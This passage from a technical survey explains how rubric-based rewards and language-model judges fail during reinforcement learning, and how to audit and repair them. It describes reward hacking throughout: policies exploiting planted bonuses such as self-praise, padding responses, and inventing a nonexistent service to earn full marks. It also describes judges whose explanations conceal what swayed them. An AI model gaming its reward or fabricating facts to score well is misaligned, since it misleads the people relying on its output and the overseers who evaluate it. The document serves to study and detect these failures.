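| C: contact | 2 | 50% | 95% | +0.090 |
| D: courtesy | 1 | 80% | 90% | +0.010 |
| E: under 200 words | 1 | 60% | 85% | +0.025 |

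The average reward rises from 0.57 to 0.74, but the pass rates show that the policy now offers help with the stairs less often, perhaps because it is writing shorter letters. They also show that about half of the gain comes from check C, so someone should find out whether the telephone numbers are real.

Pass rates can also change because the judge has changed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. If developers made a switch like this during training, pass rates could drop suddenly even though the policy had stayed the same. Rescoring a fixed set of responses guards against this. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86% of the time.

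### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) illustrates what a separate reward signal can reveal and what it can hide. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, the company looked again and found that the mentions were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. By these figures, Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as all others.

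The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the goblins. OpenAI checked whether training was adding more by comparing outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the preference. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of these words from that of the playful writing around them, which the reward was supposed to favour.

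The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI applied this reward only when those instructions were present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with these words, and a similar tendency to mention raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This makes the explanation plausible, though OpenAI didn't report repeating the training without the reward to confirm it.

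Because the Nerdy reward was separate, OpenAI could identify it and remove it without rebuilding the others. With only a combined score, the same comparison might have shown that the reward favoured goblins, but not which component was responsible. The company also retired the personality and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already started, so OpenAI told the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

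The signal's name was much less helpful, because an auditor reading a list of rewards would have seen one for a playful, nerdy style and had no reason to connect it with goblins. A plot of that reward would probably have looked fine too, since the model was becoming more playful by the reward's standard. People noticed the problem by reading what the model wrote. According to OpenAI, it never showed up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric.

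OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the signal's scores, so this isn't direct evidence about rubrics. But a criterion such as "is courteous" could fail in the same way if the judge tended to give higher scores to responses containing a particular phrase.

### Are the verdicts really separate?

People learn more from five verdicts than from a single verdict only if the judge reaches each of the five separately. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, annotators let a bad overall impression of a response affect their ratings of its individual qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and language model judges seem to show it too.

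In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and instructed them not to mix the criteria. But in one setting, the average correlation between scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Some correlation is legitimate because good responses are often good in several ways, but one this high leaves very little in each score that is specific to its criterion.

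The judges also gave an overall verdict, and Feuer and colleagues measured how much of its variation the five scores could explain. The scores left 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without reasoning first. A developer could learn almost nothing from the second judge's scores about why a response won. Computing the overall verdict from the individual scores with a formula avoids this problem, but it doesn't reduce the halo effect.

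These are old models, and raw correlations can't separate a halo effect from real differences in quality. Sunkavalli used newer judges and estimated how strongly a judge's scores for different aspects of an essay still correlated after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. For the Brazilian essays, the average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Sunkavalli also compared judges with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the judges' median was 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved, partly because such estimates depend heavily on the method. Still, these results give no reason to think that human raters would produce more independent verdicts.

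Asking about one criterion at a time helps. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper judges, separate requests for each aspect cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on medical criteria presented alone with its verdicts on the same criteria presented in a list. For Qwen3-32B, 89% of the verdicts matched, but only 36% of responses got the same verdict on every criterion. Full matches can be this rare even when most single verdicts are fairly stable. If a response has ten criteria and each verdict independently matches 89% of the time, all ten will match only about 30% of the time.

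*RubricEval* (2026) also found that judging criteria separately is more reliable but costs more. The extra cost may be modest, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that it rises much less than in proportion to the number of criteria when each is judged in a separate request.

A weak judge's verdicts may barely depend on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge by reversing the meaning of medical criteria while leaving the responses unchanged. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since a response that never mentions a doctor meets neither "advises seeing a doctor" nor "advises against seeing a doctor". But when the criterion stayed the same and a response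 written to meet it was replaced with one written to violate it, the verdict still changed in only 37.7% of cases. These results cover one small judge, but a table of pass rates from a judge like this would be weak evidence of whether responses meet the criteria.

A second judge may miss the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers without writing any text, and three ordinary language model judges. Where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human raters, 96% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer. If the judges' errors were independent, about 50% would have matched. The human raters had worked from different instructions, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of the rubric. Either way, agreement between two judges is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

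### The judge's reasons

A judge's explanation of its verdict can leave out what influenced that verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by attaching invented labels to responses. Judges tended to prefer a response labelled as written in 2025 to one labelled 1950, and a response labelled as human to one labelled as a language model's, but their justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested more kinds of cue and found that judges' explanations rarely mentioned them, even when the verdicts changed sharply.

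*Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, requires a reason for each verdict but warns that these reasons are after-the-fact rationalizations and can't replace human review. An explanation is still useful if it points to something in the response. If the judge writes that a letter passes B because it says a porter will carry shopping upstairs, a reader can check whether the letter says so and judge whether the verdict is right, even though the explanation may not be why the judge reached it.

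### More rubrics than anyone can read

The lift rubric takes less than a minute to read. Bhattarai and colleagues generated about 100,000 rubrics with 5 to 10 criteria each. At a minute per rubric, one person would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to read them all. Their automatic checks cover structure, such as whether a rubric has enough criteria and no negative weights, so a well-formatted rubric that rewards the wrong thing would pass.

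Auditors therefore have to sample. If 1% of the rubrics share a fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty rubric. If only 0.1% share it, or 100 of the 100,000 rubrics, the chance drops to 26%. The auditor also has to recognize the fault when reading the rubric.

A language model can classify every criterion instead, for example by dimension or by likely defect. The auditors then depend on another model's judgment, so they need to check some of the labels by hand. They should also avoid combining the results into one quality score. In the damaged-rubric experiments described earlier, Aich and colleagues found that their measures detected the same damage largely independently, so a single score would lose much of that information.

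Even a complete reading covers only what the rubrics check. The lift rubric has no check for escape from a fire, and neither the rubric nor its pass rates would reveal that gap. Since most criteria check that something is present, there may well be no criterion for a new bad habit.

### A short audit

Comparing early and late responses is one way to find such habits. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the reward for one planted feature at a time, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or stalled. On HealthBench, a policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

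An automated detector then received the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared responses from different stages of training to estimate when the exploitation began. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the actual start in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The planted features were fairly obvious, and this comparison didn't include runs without exploitation, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

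For the lift letter, an audit could go like this:

1. Read a random sample of rubrics, responses and verdicts. Decide whether each letter meets each check before looking at the judge's reasons.
2. Total the weight by dimension. Write down the dimensions that ought to matter before opening the rubrics, because a missing one is hard to notice afterwards.
3. Plot the pass rate of each criterion during training, and rescore a fixed set of letters to make sure that the judge hasn't changed. Look for criteria that fall while the total rises, as B does in the table above, and for sudden jumps.
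4. Compare high-scoring letters that share a suspicious feature with high-scoring letters that don't.

Suppose many late letters contain the sentence "Your comfort is our first concern." The auditors collect letters that score at least 0.8, some with the sentence and some without, and ask tenants to read them without seeing the scores. The tenants find the letters with the sentence less useful. The separate verdicts show that these letters usually pass B, although many of them say nothing else about people who cannot use the stairs. The auditors then delete the sentence and have the judge score the letters again. If the letters now fail B, the sentence accounted for 0.3 of the reward.

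## What training does to the dimensions left out

A rubric that doesn't check accuracy can still rank existing letters well. If housing managers wrote them, nearly all would give the right dates and describe real arrangements, so accuracy would hardly affect which letter is best. Training on the same rubric is riskier because it can change how accurate the letters are. If an invented offer of help scores as well as a real one, nothing in the reward stops the policy from producing more invented offers.

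### A worked example

Suppose a letter's quality depends on completeness, courtesy and accuracy, and the policy has 9 units of effort to divide among them. Effort is any limited resource the three share, such as space in the letter. The policy puts a units into completeness, b into courtesy and c into accuracy, so a + b + c = 9. Quality is √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit put into any one of the three helps less than the one before. The developers reward only completeness and courtesy, so the reward is √a + √b.

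| Stage of training | (a, b, c) | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 5) | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| Middle | (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| End | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first the reward and the quality rise together, because the policy was putting more into accuracy than the best balance requires. After (3, 3, 3) the reward keeps rising while the quality falls. By about (3.85, 3.85, 1.3) the letter is no better than before training, but a developer who watched only the reward would have seen it rise steadily from 2.83 to 3.92.

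Grading doesn't have this problem if the letters are equally accurate. If c were 3 for every letter, quality would always exceed the reward by √3, so ranking the letters by either one would give the same order.

The harm from the omission also depends on where the policy starts. A policy that starts at (3, 3, 3) can only get worse. One that starts at (0.2, 0.2, 8.6) improves in quality from 3.83 to 4.24, even though its accuracy falls to zero.

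### Two general results

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a similar result for a much wider class of cases. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine optimizes a score that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but a shared limit eventually forces the machine to give up some of one to get more of another.

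They first show that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the score, so the optimization would not be finished. This is why c ends at 0 in the worked example.

Their main theorem is that optimization will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough and that going too far in any direction makes the state impossible or undesirable. In the worked example, accuracy can't go below zero, which limits the damage. A real letter may have no such limit, since a wrong instruction about escaping a fire can do more harm than sending no letter.

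Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers reward only two of these, and whichever two they pick, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

Economists studied a related problem much earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone when only part of the work can be measured. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests covered.

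If the employer can measure the first task without error and can't measure the second at all, their formula for the best rate of pay on the first task reduces to

p = B₁ − d·B₂

Suppose an extra unit of a teacher's effort is worth 1 whether it goes to test preparation, which is measured, or to other teaching, which isn't. If each unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best rate of reward for test scores is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it displaces 1.5 units, the rate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer shouldn't reward test scores at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the two tasks compete for the same attention. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be not to train on a rubric that leaves out the essential quality.

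### When the results do not apply

The displacement d can also be negative, meaning that effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. If each unit of test preparation brings half a unit of other teaching with it, the best rate of pay rises to 1.5. A policy that learns to read the manager's notes closely to get the dates right may also get other facts right, even though nobody rewarded it for them. Completeness and brevity are much more likely to conflict, because a more complete answer usually takes more words.

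A policy that writes poorly in every respect is far from the limit that the dimensions share, so it can improve on all of them at once, including those left out of the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes what happens eventually, and a short training run may stop long before that.

They also prove that the problem disappears if the machine can hold every missing attribute at its starting level. In the worked example, holding c at 5 would leave the policy at (2, 2, 5), which is safe but rules out the improvement to (3, 3, 3). The usual penalty in language model training for moving too far from the starting model is loosely similar, but it discourages good and bad changes alike and doesn't hold any particular quality fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues included a small such penalty in the training runs described next, and their policies still got worse in several respects.

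### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Besides studying judges' mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for damage that a good judge wouldn't prevent. They had their panel of three frontier models compare responses to 500 prompts from the untrained model and from the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

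In the version without rubrics, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows results from the same exercise with HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
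| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Conciseness fell, unsurprisingly, as the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. All three models on the panel rated the trained policy lower overall.

Using a better judge during training reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even the science model trained with the strong judge beat the untrained model on only 37.6% of prompts.

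The headline contrast is somewhat less clean than it sounds, because the judges "without the rubric" still had a list of the five qualities in the table. They also had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares a detailed list for each prompt with a short general list that includes a warning about the fault in question. A panel asked only which response was better might have preferred the untrained model less often. The instructions are still reasonable ones for judging medical advice.

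The results also call for caution because models did the judging on both sides and no doctor or patient compared the responses. Each setting had one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. The trained policy won 68% of the prompts on which both panels picked a winner when judges used the physicians' rubrics, and 43% when they didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics penalize faults more than the training rubrics do, which could explain why the two panels disagreed less. But this difference can't explain why the ratings without rubrics fell less, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and those judges never saw them. A simpler explanation is that the responses changed less, growing to only about 3,400 characters.

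### Why rubrics mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by type to find out what the training rubrics rewarded. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria held 8.6%. About half of the weight was for stating particular facts. The table shows how much of the available weight the responses earned before and after training.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
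|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, all types | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Absence, all types | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Absence: no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence: other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, probably because a sentence advising the user to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer and is easy to add.

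The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. They followed the same prompts through training and found that as responses to a prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The policy may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, rather than because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

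The imbalance probably comes from how people and models write rubrics. Someone who reads one good answer can turn each of its facts into a presence criterion. Faults are harder to anticipate, because a good answer contains few or none, and a response can be misleading, padded, overconfident or off topic in too many ways to list. Reading flawed responses helps, but it reveals only the faults that occur before training. The developers of the lift letter might never have found a sample with an invented service, because no reward had yet encouraged a policy to invent one.

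A dimension included in the rubric can still suffer during training, much as an omitted one does, if it has only a few criteria and little weight. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) tracked criteria for conciseness during training and found that the reward from them declined steadily while the total reward rose.

### A perfect score for an invented service

Suppose the housing manager's notes give the dates of the closure and a telephone number but say nothing about help with the stairs. After some training, the policy writes:

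> Dear residents,
>
> The lift will be closed for repairs from 3 to 17 March. If you cannot use the stairs, our stair assistance team will help you between floors at any hour. You can book on 020 7946 0018. We are sorry for the inconvenience.

The letter gives the dates, describes help, includes the manager's number, is courteous and is well under 200 words, so it meets all five checks and scores 1.0. But the stair assistance team it mentions does not exist, so a tenant who comes home late and relies on it could be stuck on the ground floor.

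An honest draft might contain the same dates and number, with a note asking the manager to fill in what help is available. It fails check B, so it scores 0.7. If both letters are in the same group, GRPO will favour the one with the invented service.

The developers could add an absence criterion, F, "mentions no service, date or contact detail that is missing from the manager's notes". The judge would need to see the notes. A weight of 3 is too low, because it only offsets the 3 points for B that the invented letter earns and the honest one loses, so both score 10/13, or 0.77. With a weight of 5, the honest letter scores 0.80 and the invented one 0.67. F therefore has to be worth more points than the invention earns elsewhere in the rubric. A veto would also work, because the invented letter would score 0.

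F covers invented facts in general, without needing a list of them. It would catch made-up office hours or a promise of free taxis, because it compares the letter with a short list of what is true. This is harder for a medical question, where no short list contains every correct statement. F also doesn't cover faults other than invented facts, such as a patronizing tone.

### Rubric Dropout

Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting in neural networks, switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely on any one of them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to criteria. At each training step, they remove a random share of a rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. They score all responses to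 a prompt with the same reduced rubric so that the rewards remain comparable.

If one step drops checks A and C from the lift rubric, the courteous letter, which meets everything except B, scores 2/5, or 0.4. The brusque letter, which meets only A and B, scores 3/5, or 0.6. With the full rubric, the courteous letter would have won by 0.7 to 0.6. These reversals average out over many steps. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage equals the full-rubric advantage multiplied by the share of criteria kept. Dropout adds noise, mostly for responses whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion, but they present the explanation as an intuition.

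Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses to HealthBench-Hard and to ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table shows the average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
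| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The ResearchQA gains are fairly convincing, since all six are positive. The 3-point gain on HealthBench-Hard is not convincing, because Yang and colleagues ran that setting twice and the other run scored 23.1, about the same as with no dropout.

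This also makes the best dropout rate uncertain. Yang and colleagues recommend 30% to 50%. On HealthBench-Hard, the largest policy scored 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7 at rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. These scores span 2.4 points, less than the 3.1-point difference between the two identical runs with the smaller policy.

Dropout mainly prevents a decline late in training. Without it, the largest policy's HealthBench-Hard score peaked at 31.2 near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. With 50% dropout, the peak was practically the same, at 31.5. A developer who can regularly run a strong judge and keep the best version of the policy would therefore gain little from dropout. The early rise occurred even though the test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. For a while, qualities that nobody had rewarded improved along with the rewarded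 ones, as in the first part of the worked example.

Dropout is less effective when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If two criteria both check for a contact and dropout removes each with a probability of 50%, at least one remains 75% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of two identical runs of ordinary dropout, and the stronger run scored slightly higher than Block Dropout.

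### Protecting a dimension that nobody listed

The worked example shows roughly what each remedy can do if training continues until the reward stops rising. For the rows with an overall score, the developers add a judge's rating of overall quality to the rubric reward.

| What the developers add | Final (a, b, c) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 |
| Rubric Dropout | (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 |
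| Overall score that gives accuracy half its proper weight | (4.36, 4.36, 0.27) | 4.70 |
| Overall score that reflects quality exactly | (4, 4, 1) | 5.00 |
| Criterion for accuracy | (3, 3, 3) | 5.20 |

Dropout only chooses among the listed criteria, so accuracy, which is not listed, is not rewarded at any step. Dropout may still help a missing dimension indirectly by slowing the shortcuts that damage it. Late in training without dropout, every response to the science questions ran to the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. *RubricArmor* makes the related objection that changing the training procedure does not fix faults in the rubric.

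Adding a criterion for accuracy gives the best result in the table, but someone has to think of accuracy first. Evidence from training is also limited. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest targeted criteria against faults as a next step but haven't tested them. Removing the pitfall criteria from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference on HealthBench. However, that benchmark may not capture much of the benefit of avoiding faults, because presence criteria make up 76.1% of the weight in its own rubrics, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combined its failure clauses with reworded criteria, so its gains may not come from the clauses. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* proposes balancing the reward across dimensions and adding ones that the rubric doesn't cover. This could protect a dimension that the rubric's original author forgot, if the method finds it.

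Of these remedies, only an overall score could protect a dimension that no one has identified, because a judge can mark a response down for a fault that isn't on any list. The panel's low ratings of the trained medical policy suggest that judges can notice such faults, at least when their instructions mention errors and padding. Weng and colleagues trained policies on a rubric and an overall score together but didn't test whether the overall score protected anything the rubric left out. RLCF's universal requirement is a narrower version of an overall score.

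Overall scores are biased towards length, confidence and agreement, so adding one could also strengthen a bad habit the rubric already encourages. It seems sensible to give the score a modest weight and to show the judge the facts a careful reader would want. A judge without the manager's notes would probably rate the letter about the stair assistance team very highly.

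## Testing the chosen dimensions and revising them during training

Developers can find some of a rubric's gaps before training by damaging a good response in known ways and checking whether its score falls. Suppose a 150-word lift letter gives the right dates, offers a porter's help and scores 1.0. The developers write four worse versions:

| Damage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Delete the offer of help with the stairs | 0.7 |
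| Change the start of the closure from 3 March to 13 March | 1.0 |
| Add 40 words of apology | 1.0 |
| Replace the porter with a stair assistance team that doesn't exist | 1.0 |

The reward falls for only one of the four. Check A requires dates but doesn't require them to be correct, and check E has no effect until the letter reaches 200 words. The test takes little compute because it needs a judge but no training run. But it covers only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to try.

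### Searching for bad responses with full marks

RubricArmor, which an earlier section mentioned as a way to refine rubrics, uses language models to look for damage that a rubric misses. Yang and colleagues describe a loop:

1. An attacker model writes a response that has a particular defect but should still meet every criterion.
2. The judge scores the response. The attack continues only if the response earns the full reward.
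3. A quality judge confirms that the defect is present and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric, using a record of earlier attacks so that it doesn't undo earlier repairs.
5. The loop keeps the change only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The repair process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check for that error.

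Rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone favoured the better response 70.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 77.1% for RubricArmor's rubrics. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a bad response, the average fell to 71.7%, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. A model that has to imagine faults will probably list some that don't matter, and criteria based on those faults penalize good responses.

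The revised rubrics also helped in training, though less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the unrevised rubrics and 33.6% after training with RubricArmor's revised ones. Yang and colleagues call results like this indirect evidence of less reward hacking because they didn't measure how often the trained policies exploited the rubrics.

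A single model also serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't recognize will remain after every round.

### Checking progress with other judges

During training, developers can save the policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts and have two other judges evaluate them. One is stronger than the training judge and applies the same rubric. The other compares new responses with old ones without seeing the rubric. If the training reward rises while the stronger judge's score stalls, the training judge is probably making mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit. If both scores rise but the judge without the rubric prefers the older responses, as in the medical experiment in the previous section, the rubric probably leaves something out.

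The training reward can't replace these checks. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at or very near the end of training, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. But a panel is expensive, because scoring responses to 300 prompts with three frontier models takes at least 900 requests per check.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have the policy write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is

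gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

where each log-probability is an average per token. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view. It moves toward zero as the policy becomes more likely to write such responses unprompted.

For example, suppose a letter has a log-probability of −0.9 per token with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, so hiding the rubric makes a typical token about two-thirds as likely (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). If training raises the second figure to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2 and the ratio rises to 0.82.

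Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The timing of the peaks is the better evidence, because any two curves that climb early and then level off will correlate strongly. The gap stopped closing partway through training with the weak judge but kept closing to the end with the strong one.

The gap would be misleading if the rubric-guided responses got worse during training, because it could then shrink without the policy improving. In the two weak-judge runs, the panel's scores for these responses stayed roughly level. Even before training, the policy scored higher when given the rubric than it did without the rubric at any point in training.

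Stopping training at the gap's peak worked well, but the benefit over stopping at the peak of the training reward was small. For three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel reward at most 0.13% below its best value. Stopping at the training reward's peak left it between 0.45% and 1.81% below.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how closely the policy's usual responses resemble rubric-guided ones. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap was still narrowing at the end of training, so a developer who relied on it alone would have kept training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

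### When exploitation begins

The planted-bonus experiments described earlier used CHERRL, a test environment that Wang and colleagues built to study when reward hacking starts. They date the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature are both above set thresholds. Since any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common starting step.

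The table covers the six runs in which exploitation began. The odds ratio uses data from the first 60 steps. It compares the odds of the feature appearing in responses that scored above 0.5, excluding the bonus, with the odds in the rest. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common among the higher-scoring responses.

| Training prompts | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Start (step) | Detector's estimate |
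|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instruction following | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear, so a trial run of 200 steps would not have revealed it. Within each set of prompts, exploitation started later when the feature was less common in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces features that often accompany good work, which gives the policy more chances to find the bonus. This pattern is tentative because each set had only three runs, but it is a reason for developers to keep testing until training ends.

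Different thresholds put the start in the format run anywhere from step 301 to step 443, so the automated detector's late estimate is less serious than it looks. General coding agents given the same logs were less reliable, and one put the start at step 121. CHERRL's score without the bonus still comes from a judge with a rubric, so these experiments are about biased judging and provide little evidence on how to detect a missing criterion.

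### Asking people after training

After training, people outside the project should compare the new responses with older ones without knowing which is which. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind on models that write video scripts. Five computer science doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three ratings per pair. The majority preferred the script from the model trained with a changing rubric in 38 pairs, and the one from the model trained with a fixed rubric in 13. Counting each of the other nine pairs as half a win gives the changing rubric a win rate of 70.8% (95% confidence interval 60.0% to 80.8%). Screenwriters might have chosen differently, and an overall choice doesn't show which qualities improved.

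The readers of the lift letter should be tenants. They could first pick the better letter, then say when the lift closes, whom they would call and how they would get their shopping upstairs. Their answers test completeness more directly than a rating would. Someone with the manager's notes should check the facts separately. If six of 60 randomly sampled tenants can't use the stairs, only those six can report on the help that matters most to them, so the developers should recruit more tenants like them and report their answers separately.

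### Adding criteria during training

People often discover criteria while grading, and training keeps producing new kinds of response to grade. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use this to extend a rubric during training. For each prompt in each training step:

1. The current policy writes several responses, and so does a control policy, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
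2. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads eight pairs, each with one response from either policy. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. A further prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the current responses on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

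When the prompt comes up again, the procedure goes back to the original rubric and looks for new differences. If the current policy's lift letters now include "your comfort is our first concern" and the control's letters don't, o3-mini might add "avoids reassurance that gives tenants no practical information".

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for finding as many of the missing criteria as possible. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are in the rubric. Training on the rubric then pushes the policy in a somewhat wrong direction, and the size of the error is at most

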